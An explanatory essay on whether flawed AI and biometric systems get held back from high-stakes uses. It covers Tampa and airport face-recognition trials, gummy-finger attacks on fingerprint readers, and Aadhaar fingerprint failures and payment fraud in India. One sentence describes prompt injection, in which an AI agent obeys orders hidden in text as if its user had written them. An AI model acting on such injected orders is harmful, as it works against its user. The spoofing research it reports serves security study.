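# Do unreliable AI systems get kept out of high-stakes uses? The record from 2001 to 2026

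## The claim that unsafe AI gets held back, and how the record can test it

Since the 1990s, banks, police forces, welfare agencies and car companies have used artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of their decisions. AI is software that uses patterns in data to recognize, predict, write or act. Some of these uses are high-stakes, meaning that one error can take away a person's liberty, income, savings, health or life. For example, police can arrest the wrong person because of a false face match, and a welfare agency can cut off the benefit a family lives on because of a wrong fraud score. The organization that uses a system in this way is its deployer, which is often not the company that built it.

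None of these systems is free of error, and some went into use with a weakness that researchers had already described in print. The *natural brake* is the supposed tendency of an unsolved safety problem to delay or limit a system's use without any law or campaign made for the purpose. If the brake works, for example, nobody will let a machine with a serious flaw decide who goes to jail until the flaw is fixed. Regulators can relax a little if the brake is strong, because safety problems will slow AI down by themselves, but if it is weak, a published flaw protects nobody until someone acts on it.

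The clearest statement of the idea is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that long before anyone gives a system access to consequential decisions, "it would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical ..." The sentence belongs to a longer argument about advanced AI. Taken alone, it claims that a system first handles minor tasks, then proves reliable, and only then gets consequential ones. Dates can confirm or contradict that order.

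### Who does the holding back

At least three mechanisms could enforce that order, and they are not equally comforting.

Buyers might keep unsafe AI out of use by trying a system, finding that it does not work, and rejecting it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that the German state of Baden-Württemberg tried PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, and invited an outside review, which contributed to its decision not to adopt the system. But buyers judge a product by their own purposes. An agency may think a system works because it saves money, even if it wrongly accuses some of the agency's clients. Buyers can also keep an unreliable tool and have a person check its work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a human reviews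 the output before it takes effect.

Unsafe AI might also be held back by a gate, which is an approval that the deployer must obtain before use, such as a permit, a certification or a required test. Aviation is the standard example. The US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an aircraft system that has not been shown to meet this target does not fly. Rabanser and colleagues, who include both Narayanan and Kapoor, recommend something similar for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multistep tasks on their own. An organization could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into real work. Their recommendation suggests that such gates were not yet routine in 2026. When an old, general safety rule happens to stop an AI system, the delay can count partly as evidence for the natural brake. But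 when lawmakers write a rule to stop that system, the delay shows that regulation works, which is nearly the opposite of showing that it is unnecessary.

The weakest mechanism is for somebody to switch a system off after it has gone into use and hurt people. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance program. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a state court invalidated the algorithm, and that the state gave it up three years after one recipient had asked officials to turn it off. The case fits the claim that bad systems get stopped only if that claim allows them to be put to consequential use first.

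The available counts tend to support this last mechanism. Redden and colleagues found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Eighteen were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. The city ordinances among them followed years of campaigning, so these 18 cases offer little evidence about whether unsafe AI gets held back without such pressure. Of the other 43, 3 ended in development, 9 after a pilot, and 31 after the system had gone into use. Critical press coverage figured in 17 of the 31, and a government review or legal challenge in 18. The same list gives the buyer version some support, because officials' own doubts about effectiveness contributed to the decision in half of all the cases. But officials can develop those doubts after years of use as easily as during a pilot,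 and the published totals do not show how often each happened.

### Kinds of unreliability

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a much-cited survey of failures by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, begins its abstract with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work." From a crowdsourced repository of more than 800 incidents, they kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a product said to be AI or data-driven caused the reported harm. They sorted these failures into four classes.

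Some systems attempt impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face, which no data could ever support. Others suffer from engineering failures. Idaho's formula for setting Medicaid assistance relied on records so poor that its builders had to discard two thirds of them before they started. Post-deployment failures occur when a system meets conditions its designers did not plan for. For example, when asked what to do during a seizure, a language model in Google's search engine returned advice on what *not* to do. In communication failures, the seller claims more than the product can deliver. The cancer hospital MD Anderson did eventually reject IBM's Watson, but several years late and after spending $62 million with no results.

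A repository of incidents contains no successes, so it cannot be used to put a percentage on the "often" in that opening sentence. Raji and colleagues do establish that many products reached real users without doing their basic job. Whether the deployers could have known this beforehand is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on which of three recurring kinds of unreliability is involved.

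*Average error* is how often the system is wrong overall, and sometimes nobody knows it. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service ran voice recognition on English tests that foreign students had taken in Britain, to find people who had sent someone else to sit the exam. The service classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office started cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts later put the error rate anywhere between 1% and 30%.

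Even a well-measured average success rate doesn't show how predictable an agent is. Suppose one agent always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of completing any task. Both average 90%, but a deployer could work around the first agent's failures by giving the tenth task to a person. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference in consistency by taking the success rate *p* for each task, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. The researchers ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability, though the newest models broke rules less often and gave better estimates of their own confidence. A deployer who waits for a more capable model may therefore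 not get a proportionately more dependable one.

*Group error* means that a system performs worse on some people than on others. The overall error rate can hide this almost completely. If a system errs on 10% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and on 0.5% of everyone else, its overall error rate is just under 1%. Facial recognition became the best-known example after an audit called Gender Shades measured racial and gender gaps in commercial products. According to Johnson and colleagues, many organizations cited that audit when they later suspended the technology.

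*Failure under deliberate attack* is different because an attacker chooses the input. A system that errs once in a million ordinary cases may err every time on an input designed to fool it. An attacker can present a sensor with a physical fake, such as an artificial finger, a photograph or a cloned voice (a presentation attack), or alter an image so that a machine misreads it (an adversarial example, the subject of a large research literature since 2013). An attacker can also hide orders in a text that an AI agent then obeys as if its user had written them (prompt injection). Averages over ordinary cases don't reveal these failures, and Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements.

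### Small error rates and rare targets

A low average error rate can be misleading when a system searches a crowd for a few people. Suppose that cameras scan 100,000 faces, 20 of which belong to people on a police list. If the system detects 90% of the people on the list and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of everyone else, it will correctly flag 18 people and wrongly flag about 100.

- Wanted people: 20 × 90% = 18 true alerts.
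- Everyone else: 99,980 × 0.1% ≈ 100 false alerts.

So 18 of about 118 alerts are right. The system correctly clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent people, but 85% of its alerts are wrong because there are 5,000 innocent people for each wanted one. The *base rate* is the share of people checked who are actually what the system is looking for. When it is tiny, false positives far outnumber true ones. The same arithmetic applies to a welfare agency looking for fraud.

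It also means that "the error rate" can refer to two very different numbers, one per face and one per alert. The example is close to where London's Metropolitan Police once stood and far from where the force stands now. False alerts fell from 87.5% of its alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, the South East Londoner reported. Per face, the force puts its false alert rate at 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*; at that rate the 100,000 faces above would produce less than one false alert alongside the 18 true ones. (Eight of the ten false alerts in that count involved Black people. The force says that this is not statistically significant. With ten errors in all, a real gap between groups would be hard to prove and hard to rule out.)

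Even with a better matcher, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how many of the people scanned are wanted, so where a system is used can matter as much as how accurate it is. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), an account by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The error rate per face, about 0.0003%, matched the Metropolitan Police's figure, but the only alert was wrong. In the first four deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), all at places the force had marked as crime hotspots, cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and raised 33 alerts, none recorded as false.

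### When a flaw should put a deployer off

Suppose that a deployer knows about a flaw and can put numbers on it. Using the system brings it a benefit *B*. The system's errors will do an expected harm *H*, which is the probability of each harm times its size, added up over everyone affected. The deployer pays only a share *s* of that harm itself, through damages, fines, lost customers or repairs. If it looks only to its own accounts, it deploys when

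*B* > *s* × *H*.

If a flawed system brings its deployer a benefit of 2 million and causes an expected harm of 5 million, in any currency, using it leaves the world 3 million worse off. A deployer that pays for 10% of the harm would expect to pay 0.5 million and gain 1.5 million overall, so it uses the system. A deployer of the same flawed system that pays for 90% of the harm would expect to pay 4.5 million and lose 2.5 million overall, so it holds back. A deployer breaks even if it pays for 40% of the harm.

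This can guide a reader of the cases to look for who bore the costs, but it proves nothing about the cases themselves. Nobody has measured these quantities for most real systems, and a police chief or a minister does not tally them anyway. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of older hazards such as asbestos, observed that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act are more diffuse and come later. Algorithms seem to fit this pattern. Most owners of the abandoned systems that Johnson and colleagues studied paid no financial compensation. In Arkansas, a settlement gave $460,000 to three plaintiffs, and hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing.

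Deployers can also easily underestimate the harm. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most AI agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so a deployer can see only small mistakes for a long time and still badly underestimate *H*.

The rule also separates the three mechanisms. A buyer refuses when *B* is small or its own losses would be large. A gate can stop a deployer that would profit from going ahead. Harm takes effect late, by revealing the true *H* or by prompting lawsuits that raise *s*.

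### Three dates and a label

Testing the claim on a particular system takes three dates. When had somebody documented the flaw, somewhere that the deployer could have found it? When did the deployer put the system to high-stakes use? When, if ever, did anyone fix, limit or stop it? A weakness that was on record before the use began is a *known flaw*, and only known flaws can test the brake, since nobody holds a system back over a problem they could not have heard of. The outcome then gets one of four labels:

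- *Delayed*: the use waited for a fix.
- *Restricted*: the use went ahead within limits set by the flaw, for instance with a person checking each result.
- *Ignored*: the use went ahead unchanged.
- *Withdrawn after harm*: the use stopped only once people had been hurt.

A working brake should produce delays and restrictions. A long-lived system can collect several labels, one for each use or period.

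The European Environment Agency set a precedent for this when it had specialists work through fourteen hazards and report when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators then did, and what the consequences of that action or inaction were. For asbestos, the first warning came in 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane described the injurious effects of its dust. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. The agency concluded that governments had clearly ignored many early warnings, and even some "loud and late" ones. It also admitted that all its cases were hazards that people had wrongly taken for harmless. It asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but none proved suitable.

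Later researchers looked for that missing half, among them Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), but how to classify the cases was disputed. An earlier study had examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as genuine. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study's criteria counted many highly uncertain risks as real. Restrictions on AI could be misclassified too, since someone who favors the claim that unsafe AI gets held back can count a token warning notice as a restriction, while an opponent can dismiss a serious restriction as token. A classification is therefore useful only if it comes with the dates and the actual limits on use.

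The harder problem is that some cases leave much less of a record than others. A wrongful arrest produces a lawsuit and newspaper stories, while a system that an agency tries for three months and drops produces, at most, an internal memo. Redden and colleagues found their 61 cases by asking experts and searching public documents, and say that the list may not be exhaustive. Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 partly for how much public documentation each had, which favors well-publicized cases.

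Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit system, shows how much AI work can stay out of public view, whether it is abandoned or used. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025), following The Guardian, reported that the department had shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including two it had described as promising only two months earlier. This may be a case of unsafe AI being held back, or it may equally be ordinary trial and error, as the government implied when it said that such projects are deliberately short. For several years the department also used machine learning to detect benefit fraud and told the public very little about it, so Currie and Spring (2025) had to piece the practice together from freedom of information requests.

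Unreported refusals would make the record understate how often unsafe AI gets held back, while unreported deployments would make the record overstate it, and nobody knows how common either is. One well-dated case in which a deployer ignored a known flaw is enough to refute the claim that unsafe AI always gets held back, but such cases can't show how often it does, however many there are. Estimating that frequency would require a list of every system that deployers considered, including the ones they turned down, and Redden and colleagues found that most government bodies did not publish a list even of the systems they were using.

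## Airport face recognition and fake fingerprints, 2001 to 2005

In 2002, airports in Boston and Palm Beach, Florida, tested face recognition and rejected it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that opposed the technology, obtained the results through state open-records laws. In the same year, researchers in Japan and Germany showed that cheap fakes could fool fingerprint readers then on the market, but companies kept selling such readers. Buyers reacted very differently to the two technologies, although both had serious flaws that were public.

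### Cameras in Tampa

Tampa's police tried face recognition at the Super Bowl, the American football championship, on January 28, 2001. The security firm Graphco lent them a system free for a week, with software from the company Viisage. Time's *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl* reported that the system scanned 72,000 spectators. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), it produced 19 matches, none of them to a serious criminal. The police arrested nobody. Nobody knew how many wanted people were in the stadium, so the number the system missed is unknown. A police spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the department liked the system very much.

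On June 29 the same department began a longer trial in Ybor City, a nightlife district with 36 police cameras. The trial used FaceIt, a rival program made by Visionics. FaceIt reduced each face to measurements and compared them with a database of up to 30,000 photographs, Time reported. It raised an alarm when the similarity passed a threshold. With a stricter threshold, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more wanted people.

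US government tests in 1996 and 2000 had already shown that face recognition programs did much worse on video than on standard photographs, according to Gates (2010) in *The Tampa “Smart CCTV” Experiment*. Changes in pose, lighting and distance all reduced their accuracy. Stanley and Steinhardt (2002) write in *Drawing a Blank*, an ACLU report, that immigration officials had also tried the technology on people in cars at the Mexican border and abandoned it.

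Stanley and Steinhardt obtained the Tampa operators' logs. On four days in July 2001 the system raised 14 alarms, all of them false. Two matched a passer-by with someone of the opposite sex. The later log sheets were blank, either because the police had set a stricter threshold or because operators had stopped writing down false alarms. The police stopped using the system after August 11. Bill Todd, the detective who had brought it to Tampa, explained that a reorganization of police districts meant training new officers. The ACLU doubted the police would leave a useful tool idle for that reason.

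Visionics upgraded the system to search six video feeds at once, and in May 2002 the Tampa police still planned to recommend keeping it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Ybor City Surveillance Cameras Yielding No Arrests* (2002). They dropped it in August 2003. In a statement included in Nextgov's *Tampa drops face software* (2003), they described the software as reliable in testing but said it had led to no identifications or arrests.

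The zero is weaker evidence about the software than it looks, because operators checked so few faces that even a perfect program would have missed nearly every wanted person in the street. Police1 reported that at first only one of the 36 cameras could use the program at a time, and operators had to zoom in on each face by hand. On one July night an operator captured 457 faces. Estimates of the weekend crowd ranged from 30,000 to 125,000, so the operator checked somewhere between one visitor in 66 and one in 270.

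### The airport trials

The attacks of September 11, 2001 made officials much more enthusiastic about face recognition. That summer Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, had called for a congressional inquiry into police use of it. By the time of the October hearings, Gates writes, the discussion was about how quickly airports and borders could get it.

The Palm Beach County Department of Airports tested face recognition at one security checkpoint for eight weeks from March 2002, using equipment on loan from Visionics. Fifteen employees volunteered to play the suspects, and the database held 250 photographs. The department's *Facial Recognition System Test (Phase I) Summary* (2002) gives interim results for the first four weeks. The volunteers made 958 attempts, and the system recognized them 455 times, or 47%. It did worse when they wore glasses or turned their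 heads by 15 to 30 degrees, and it needed strong directional light. About 0.4% of some 10,000 daily face captures produced false alarms, or about 40 a day and two to three an hour.

The same results show how a test can make a system that looks for rare targets seem more accurate than it would be in normal use. Of 3,455 alarms, 2,374 (69%) were correct. But the volunteers kept walking past the cameras on purpose, and one pass could set off several alarms. Without the volunteers, almost every alarm would have been false. ACLU's *Flaws in Face-Recognition at Palm Beach Airport* (2002) notes that there was no sign that the system flagged anyone else in the database.

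A Visionics spokeswoman defended the result in The Independent, arguing that the system wouldn't have been a failure if it had caught nine of the 19 hijackers on September 11, since that might have stopped the whole operation. This is a fair point about misses, since a checkpoint that stops half of all terrorists is better than one that stops none, but it doesn't address the false alarms. The airport's managers didn't adopt the system. They concluded that it made too few matches and too many false ones, according to Swabey's *Airport facial recognition trial falls flat*.

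Boston's Logan Airport had more reason than most to want face recognition to work, because ten of the September 11 hijackers had boarded there. The Massachusetts Port Authority, which runs the airport, tested two systems between January and April 2002, one from Viisage and one from Visionics, which soon merged into Identix. The ACLU of Massachusetts told the airport that government studies pointed to many misses and huge numbers of false alarms. Forty employees played the suspects. *Airport anti-terror systems flub tests* (Willing, 2003) reported that the systems detected them 153 times and missed them 96 times, a detection rate of 61%.

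Accounts of Logan's false alarms conflict. Kiosk Marketplace's *ACLU* (2003), summarizing a Boston Globe story, reports only three false matches. But according to the ACLU (2003), the security contractor who wrote the airport's report called the number of false positives "excessive" and said that each workstation needed at least two people. The contractor's account is easier to believe, because three false alarms in three months are unlikely to have exhausted a lone operator. The airport rejected the technology that summer. A year later Viisage's new chief executive, Bernard Bailey, agreed that it wasn't ready for airports and said that it had been hyped far beyond its capabilities.

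The airports tested the systems, found the flaw and kept them out of service, so their outcome is *delayed*. Tampa is harder to label. Its police went ahead despite the published tests, so their first months count as *ignored*. They stopped before anyone reported a wrongful arrest, so what followed is closer to *delayed* than to *withdrawn after harm*. They later returned to face recognition with still photographs of stopped drivers, and by 2010 they had made more than 500 arrests that way, according to IAPP's *This week in privacy history the snooper bowl* (2010).

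The flaw held back searches of crowds but not face recognition as a whole. An Identix spokesman told Willing that the technology was much better at one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveler with a passport photo. A government test in 2002 had found more than 90% correct matches in that kind of use. The State Department said Logan's results wouldn't affect its plans. From October 2004, 27 countries whose citizens could visit the United States without a visa were to issue passports with photos suited to face recognition. Moving from crowds to passports counts as *restricted*, and it made technical sense because a passport officer checks one face against one photograph.

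### Fake fingers

Fingerprint readers, by contrast, worked well until somebody tried to cheat them. Tsutomu Matsumoto and his colleagues at Yokohama National University tested 11 commercial readers with gelatin fingers, and all 11 accepted them. Lemos (2002) reports in *This hacker's got the gummy touch* that copies taken from a cooperating person's finger succeeded 70% to 95% of the time. Copies of prints left on a surface such as glass succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, which is more worrying because they can be made without the victim's knowledge. In a further experiment, nine of the 11 readers accepted silicone fingers at very high rates. Matsumoto writes in *Gummy and Conductive Silicone Rubber Fingers* that the other two seemed to check color.

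The same year, the German computer magazine c't published a broader test by Thalheim, Krissler and Ziegler, which appeared in English as eWeek's *Body Check* (2002). They took 11 products from a trade fair: nine fingerprint readers, an iris scanner and a face recognition program for logging on to a computer. Two of the fingerprint readers worked too badly to test. The testers got past all the others with fakes or simple tricks. They gave few exact success rates, though one trick worked almost every time on a well-known Siemens reader. A heat-sensing reader was much harder to fool than the rest, but they fooled it too. The magazine judged the products closer to toys than to serious security measures and told readers to add a password or PIN.

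It is unclear how much buyers could have known before 2002. Vance Bjorn, chief technology officer of the reader maker Digital Persona, told Lemos that the gelatin results were no great surprise, so at least one maker had expected the problem. Two German institutes had deliberately tried to break such systems in 2001 but never published the results, which the magazine blamed on pressure from manufacturers. Matsumoto complained that tests with artificial fingers rarely reached the public. After mid-2002, however, any buyer who looked could find out about the problem.

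The makers mostly promised to do better or played the results down. Siemens couldn't explain how the testers had fooled its reader and said it would pay more attention to the problem. Panasonic said its iris scanner was a prototype that it would redesign for the German market, although American shops already sold it. Bjorn said makers could add checks for temperature, electrical resistance or a pulse, but that customers wanted a quick touch and would have to "drive the need" for anything more.

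The tests don't seem to have put customers off. The industry expected worldwide biometric sales to pass 500 million euros in 2002, but that forecast came before buyers could react to the tests, so it can't show whether sales slowed. Better evidence comes from Chaos Computer Club's *Hacking fingerprint recognition systems* (2006), a talk to security specialists in which Krissler listed sensors he had fooled in IBM ThinkPad laptops, a Microsoft reader and iPAQ handheld computers. The list again included the Siemens reader. By then large computer companies were putting fingerprint sensors into ordinary products, and homemade fakes still worked on them.

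Governments moved more slowly, because of ordinary error rates rather than fake fingers. In April 2002, in answer to a question in parliament about those error rates, the German interior ministry said it would introduce no bill on biometric identity documents until large pilot projects had tested the technology. Germany's information security office, the BSI, later tested face, fingerprint and iris systems on more than 2,000 people. According to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the systems wrongly rejected between 3% and 23% of participants. The club complained in 2005 that lawmakers had completely ignored the study.

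The label for fingerprint readers on the open market is *ignored*, with the reservation that most of their uses weren't high-stakes. The flaw was serious, but most of the readers guarded personal computers, and their makers told the magazine that none was meant for high-security use.

### Why buyers rejected one and kept the other

One explanation is that the face systems failed in front of their operators every day, while the fingerprint readers failed only under attack. A guard at Palm Beach would have faced a false alarm every 20 to 30 minutes. Someone whose fingerprint reader works every morning has no reason to suspect that it would also accept a fake finger made of gelatin. The German magazine's test offers a little evidence for this explanation. Two of the readers sometimes needed 30 attempts to recognize a registered user, and the testers gave up on them without testing them against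 attacks.

The explanation also accounts for the makers' reluctance to add checks against fakes. Such checks tend to make a system reject legitimate users more often, which customers see daily, while they almost never see a fake get through. When the German testers switched on such a check in the face recognition program, it stopped photographs but not a short video, and registered users seldom got in on the first try.

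But operators noticed only the face systems' false alarms, since a wanted person whom the camera missed walked past without an alert. The airports learned about their misses by sending volunteers past the cameras and counting how many the systems failed to recognize. Tampa's police had no such count from the street, and they took two years to reach the decision that the airports reached in months.

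Some systems also stayed in use after visibly failing. When Tampa gave up its system, police in Virginia Beach, Virginia, had run face recognition cameras for about a year without a match, and they maintained that the system worked. The London borough of Newham had installed Visionics software in 1998 partly to reduce fear of crime, and its security chief spoke of raising criminals' "perception" of the chance of detection. A deployer with that aim can be satisfied with a system even if it never finds anyone.

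Price does little to explain why Palm Beach and Tampa dropped face recognition. Visionics lent Palm Beach its equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Smile, you're on police camera* reports that Tampa's software was to cost $30,000 after a free first year, while Gates describes both years as free. Staff time was probably the larger expense, but much of it went to handling false alarms.

Public protest is a stronger rival explanation for the end of Tampa's trial. Fifteen of the 19 people who addressed the city council in 2001 opposed the cameras, according to a post on the Politech mailing list, and the council split 3–3 on asking the mayor to end the trial. The police continued anyway and stopped two years later, when the press had largely lost interest. Their spokesman said the reason was the lack of arrests, not privacy. Police have an obvious motive to deny giving in to protesters,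 but the timing supports him. So does Todd's remark to The Christian Science Monitor, in the trial's second week, that the police would probably not continue without arrests. Gates thinks the protest mattered indirectly, because the police needed a success story to justify an unpopular system and never got one. That seems right for Tampa, but it doesn't explain the airports, whose managers judged the systems by tests on volunteers and didn't need an arrest.

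The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is that the two uses differed in what was at stake and who bore the burden of errors. The airports wanted to catch terrorists, and they would have had to staff every false alarm themselves. A fingerprint reader on a home computer protected much less, and its maker lost little when somebody broke in. Rare failures, low stakes and a seller who didn't bear the losses all favored keeping the fingerprint readers on sale, so this comparison can't show which of these mattered. Fingerprint payments later provided a harder test, because a fake finger could then cost someone money.

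## Fingerprints, faces and voices as keys to phones, bank accounts and welfare, 2009 to 2026

In January 2009 the Indian government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) to give every resident a number, now known as Aadhaar, tied to their fingerprints, irises and face. No country had tried a biometric system on 1.2 billion people. Over the next decade Indians began to use the number and a fingerprint to collect subsidized food, claim wages for public works and withdraw cash. Someone whose fingerprint was misread could lose a month's grain, and a thief who copied a fingerprint could empty the owner's bank account. Phone makers, passport offices and banks elsewhere adopted biometric checks in the same years, and they handled the weaknesses very differently.

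### What Indian officials knew at the start

Indian officials knew that fingerprints would fail some of the people who most needed the system. Rediff's *UIDAI may go for eye scan, fingerprints in rural India* (November 2009) reported that heavy manual labor wears fingerprints away, and that India's identification authority might compensate by taking all ten prints and an eye scan.

A month later the authority's expert committee published its own assessment, UIDAI's *Biometrics Design Standards For UID Applications* (2009). The committee had analyzed more than 250,000 fingerprint images from 25,000 people, nearly all of them from rural areas. It concluded that Indian prints could be as good as those in developed countries if operators followed procedures and used good devices, but that quality "drops precipitously" if they didn't. It also noted that the best published results came from databases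 of up to 50 million people.

The committee worried mostly about enrollment, where it wanted to stop anyone from getting two numbers. For everyday checks it accepted poorer images and cheaper scanners, and it wrote that operators would need another way to identify people whose fingerprints failed. Its fingerprint standards did not include a liveness check, which tests whether a scanner is reading a living finger or a fake. Seven years earlier, testers in Japan and Germany had fooled nearly every reader they tried.

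India's 2012 rules for certifying scanners tested for ordinary errors but, again, not for attacks. STQC's *UIDAI Biometric Device Specifications (Authentication)* (2012), issued by a government testing directorate, granted final certification only to scanners that wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of genuine users while accepting no more than one stranger in 10,000. It listed liveness detection only as "Preferable."

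### Failed matches and lost rations

Fingerprint checks were 98% accurate in a 2012 trial, but results in daily use were worse. *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, gives yearly match rates between 90.9% (in 2015) and 95.0% (in 2014). The ministry argued that a failed match isn't necessarily an error, because it can also mean an impostor or a mistyped number.

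That argument is harder to accept for government services, where checks were failing more often. In March 2018 the authority's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, showed the Supreme Court that the success rate for those services had fallen from 96.4% in 2013 to 88% in 2018, according to The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time*. HuffPost India (2017) reported that 36% of checks in Telangana state's rural jobs program had failed in early 2017, which a senior official blamed on "human error."

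A failed Aadhaar check doesn't have to stop anyone from getting food. Regulations from 2016 required every organization using Aadhaar to have a backup, and Pandey promised the court that nobody would lose benefits over a failed check, according to Scroll's *100% Aadhaar authentication is not possible*. Many people also succeed when they try again. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (2019) found that 94,030 of 3.77 million ration cards, or 2.5%, failed in the first half of December 2017. According to a summary of the same research, 92% of those failures were due to biometric mismatch, but only 5,264 cards failed in both November and December.

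Shopkeepers were supposed to override the machine when it rejected genuine beneficiaries, but this backup did not always work. A survey covered by Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar* found that failed authentication excluded 1.2% of food-ration beneficiaries in Rajasthan, a figure that should have been zero.

The most careful measurement comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), which studied the food-ration program in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. A randomized experiment compared areas that introduced fingerprint checks at ration shops early with areas that introduced them later. The researchers also ran a natural experiment based on a later policy change that they didn't control. They found that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries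 lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. That figure covers the effects of the stricter identity rules as a whole, not just misread fingerprints.

Researchers dispute whether the people of Jharkhand got anything in return. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his coauthors argue that the experiment produced no evidence that fingerprint checks reduced theft from the program. The disagreement is about which reform reduced corruption. Corruption fell after the state started using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them, and that change was not part of the randomized comparison. If Drèze is right, the checks alone took food from some families and saved nothing. Muralidharan and colleagues seem to share some of this concern, since the first of five policy suggestions in their summary of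 a decade's research is to build in safeguards.

India's Supreme Court still let the program continue. Its ruling, *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018), includes figures showing that fingerprint checks failed for 37 million of 616 million people, or 6%. The failure rate for iris scans, which far fewer people had used, was 8.5%. According to Human Rights Watch's *India* (2018), the court let the government require Aadhaar for benefits and tax returns but restricted other uses.

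This case counts as *restricted* under the rules, which required a backup for people the machine failed, but as *ignored* in shops that didn't use the backup. The beneficiaries bore the loss. A welfare department saves money when it turns away an eligible family, so it had little financial reason to act quickly.

### Copied fingerprints and emptied accounts

Wrong rejections at least happened in front of a shopkeeper. Wrong acceptances went unseen until the customer checked the balance.

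The Aadhaar-enabled Payment System lets people withdraw cash from a local agent who carries a small machine. The customer gives an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, with no card or PIN. This is useful in villages without a bank branch. In April 2023 the government counted more than 200 million transactions through the system and a related network of small cash machines.

Many customers had never asked for fingerprint payments. In 2017 the Indian government ordered people to link their bank accounts to Aadhaar, and linking an account automatically switched the payments on, according to Scroll's *Stolen fingerprints, empty bank accounts*. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that linking was not mandatory, but banks gave customers no way to unlink their accounts. Srinivas Kodali, a researcher quoted by Scroll, compared the Aadhaar number to a username and the fingerprint to a password that its owner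 can never change and leaves on everything they touch.

Thieves obtained people's Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints and used them to take money from bank accounts. In April 2023 Pushpendra Singh went to his mother's bank in Haryana and found that her account, which had recently received the proceeds of a land sale, was empty. He said the manager told him that someone had used her Aadhaar number and fingerprint. Police traced such thefts partly to fingerprints on land records that state governments had put online.

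By then India had added a liveness check. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *New Security Mechanism for Aadhaar Based Fingerprint Authentication* (2023) dates it to February 28, 2023, nearly 11 years after the scanner rules had called such checks preferable. The software uses machine learning to tell a live finger from what the ministry called a "spoofed/gummy finger." The Japanese researchers of 2002 had also used the word "gummy." The minister told parliament that the system would detect and stop any attempt with a fake, and that a few organizations had asked for more time to prepare.

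The fraud continued. In June 2023 the member of parliament John Brittas complained to the prime minister that the payment system could not distinguish a live finger from a silicone one and that the fraud's victims were often the most vulnerable people in society, according to Biometric Update's *Indian PM warned of rising Aadhaar payment fraud*. In October the home ministry told parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that criminals were still using "dummy fingers or rubber fingers." The committee's report, *Digital Payment and Online Security Measures for Data Protection* (2024), doesn't say whether the fakes had passed the new check or whether the thieves had found agents whose software lacked it.

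The size of the problem is also uncertain. The committee's report lists 3,986 complaints of fraud through stolen biometrics in 2023, less than 0.4% of the complaints in the same table. It lists none for earlier years because the category was new. A home ministry study found that the payment system as a whole accounted for 11% of cyber financial fraud in 2023, according to Scroll's *11% of cyber financial frauds done through Aadhaar-enabled payment in 2023*. Part of the gap is probably due to other kinds of cheating, such as agents who hand over less cash than they record.

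After the complaints came a series of restrictions:

- In October 2023 the national payments operator told banks to switch off fingerprint payments on accounts that had not used them for 12 months. It exempted basic accounts and accounts that receive government benefits.
- By July 2024 agents had to verify their own identity with a biometric for each transaction, according to a list of measures that the government gave the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament.
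- The central bank issued rules on vetting agents in June 2025, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Reserve Bank of India's *RBI issues directions on due diligence of Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025). It had published a draft 11 months earlier.

The October 2023 exemption is understandable, because people who live on benefits may have no other easy way to get cash, but it left the service switched on for the people who could least afford to have money stolen.

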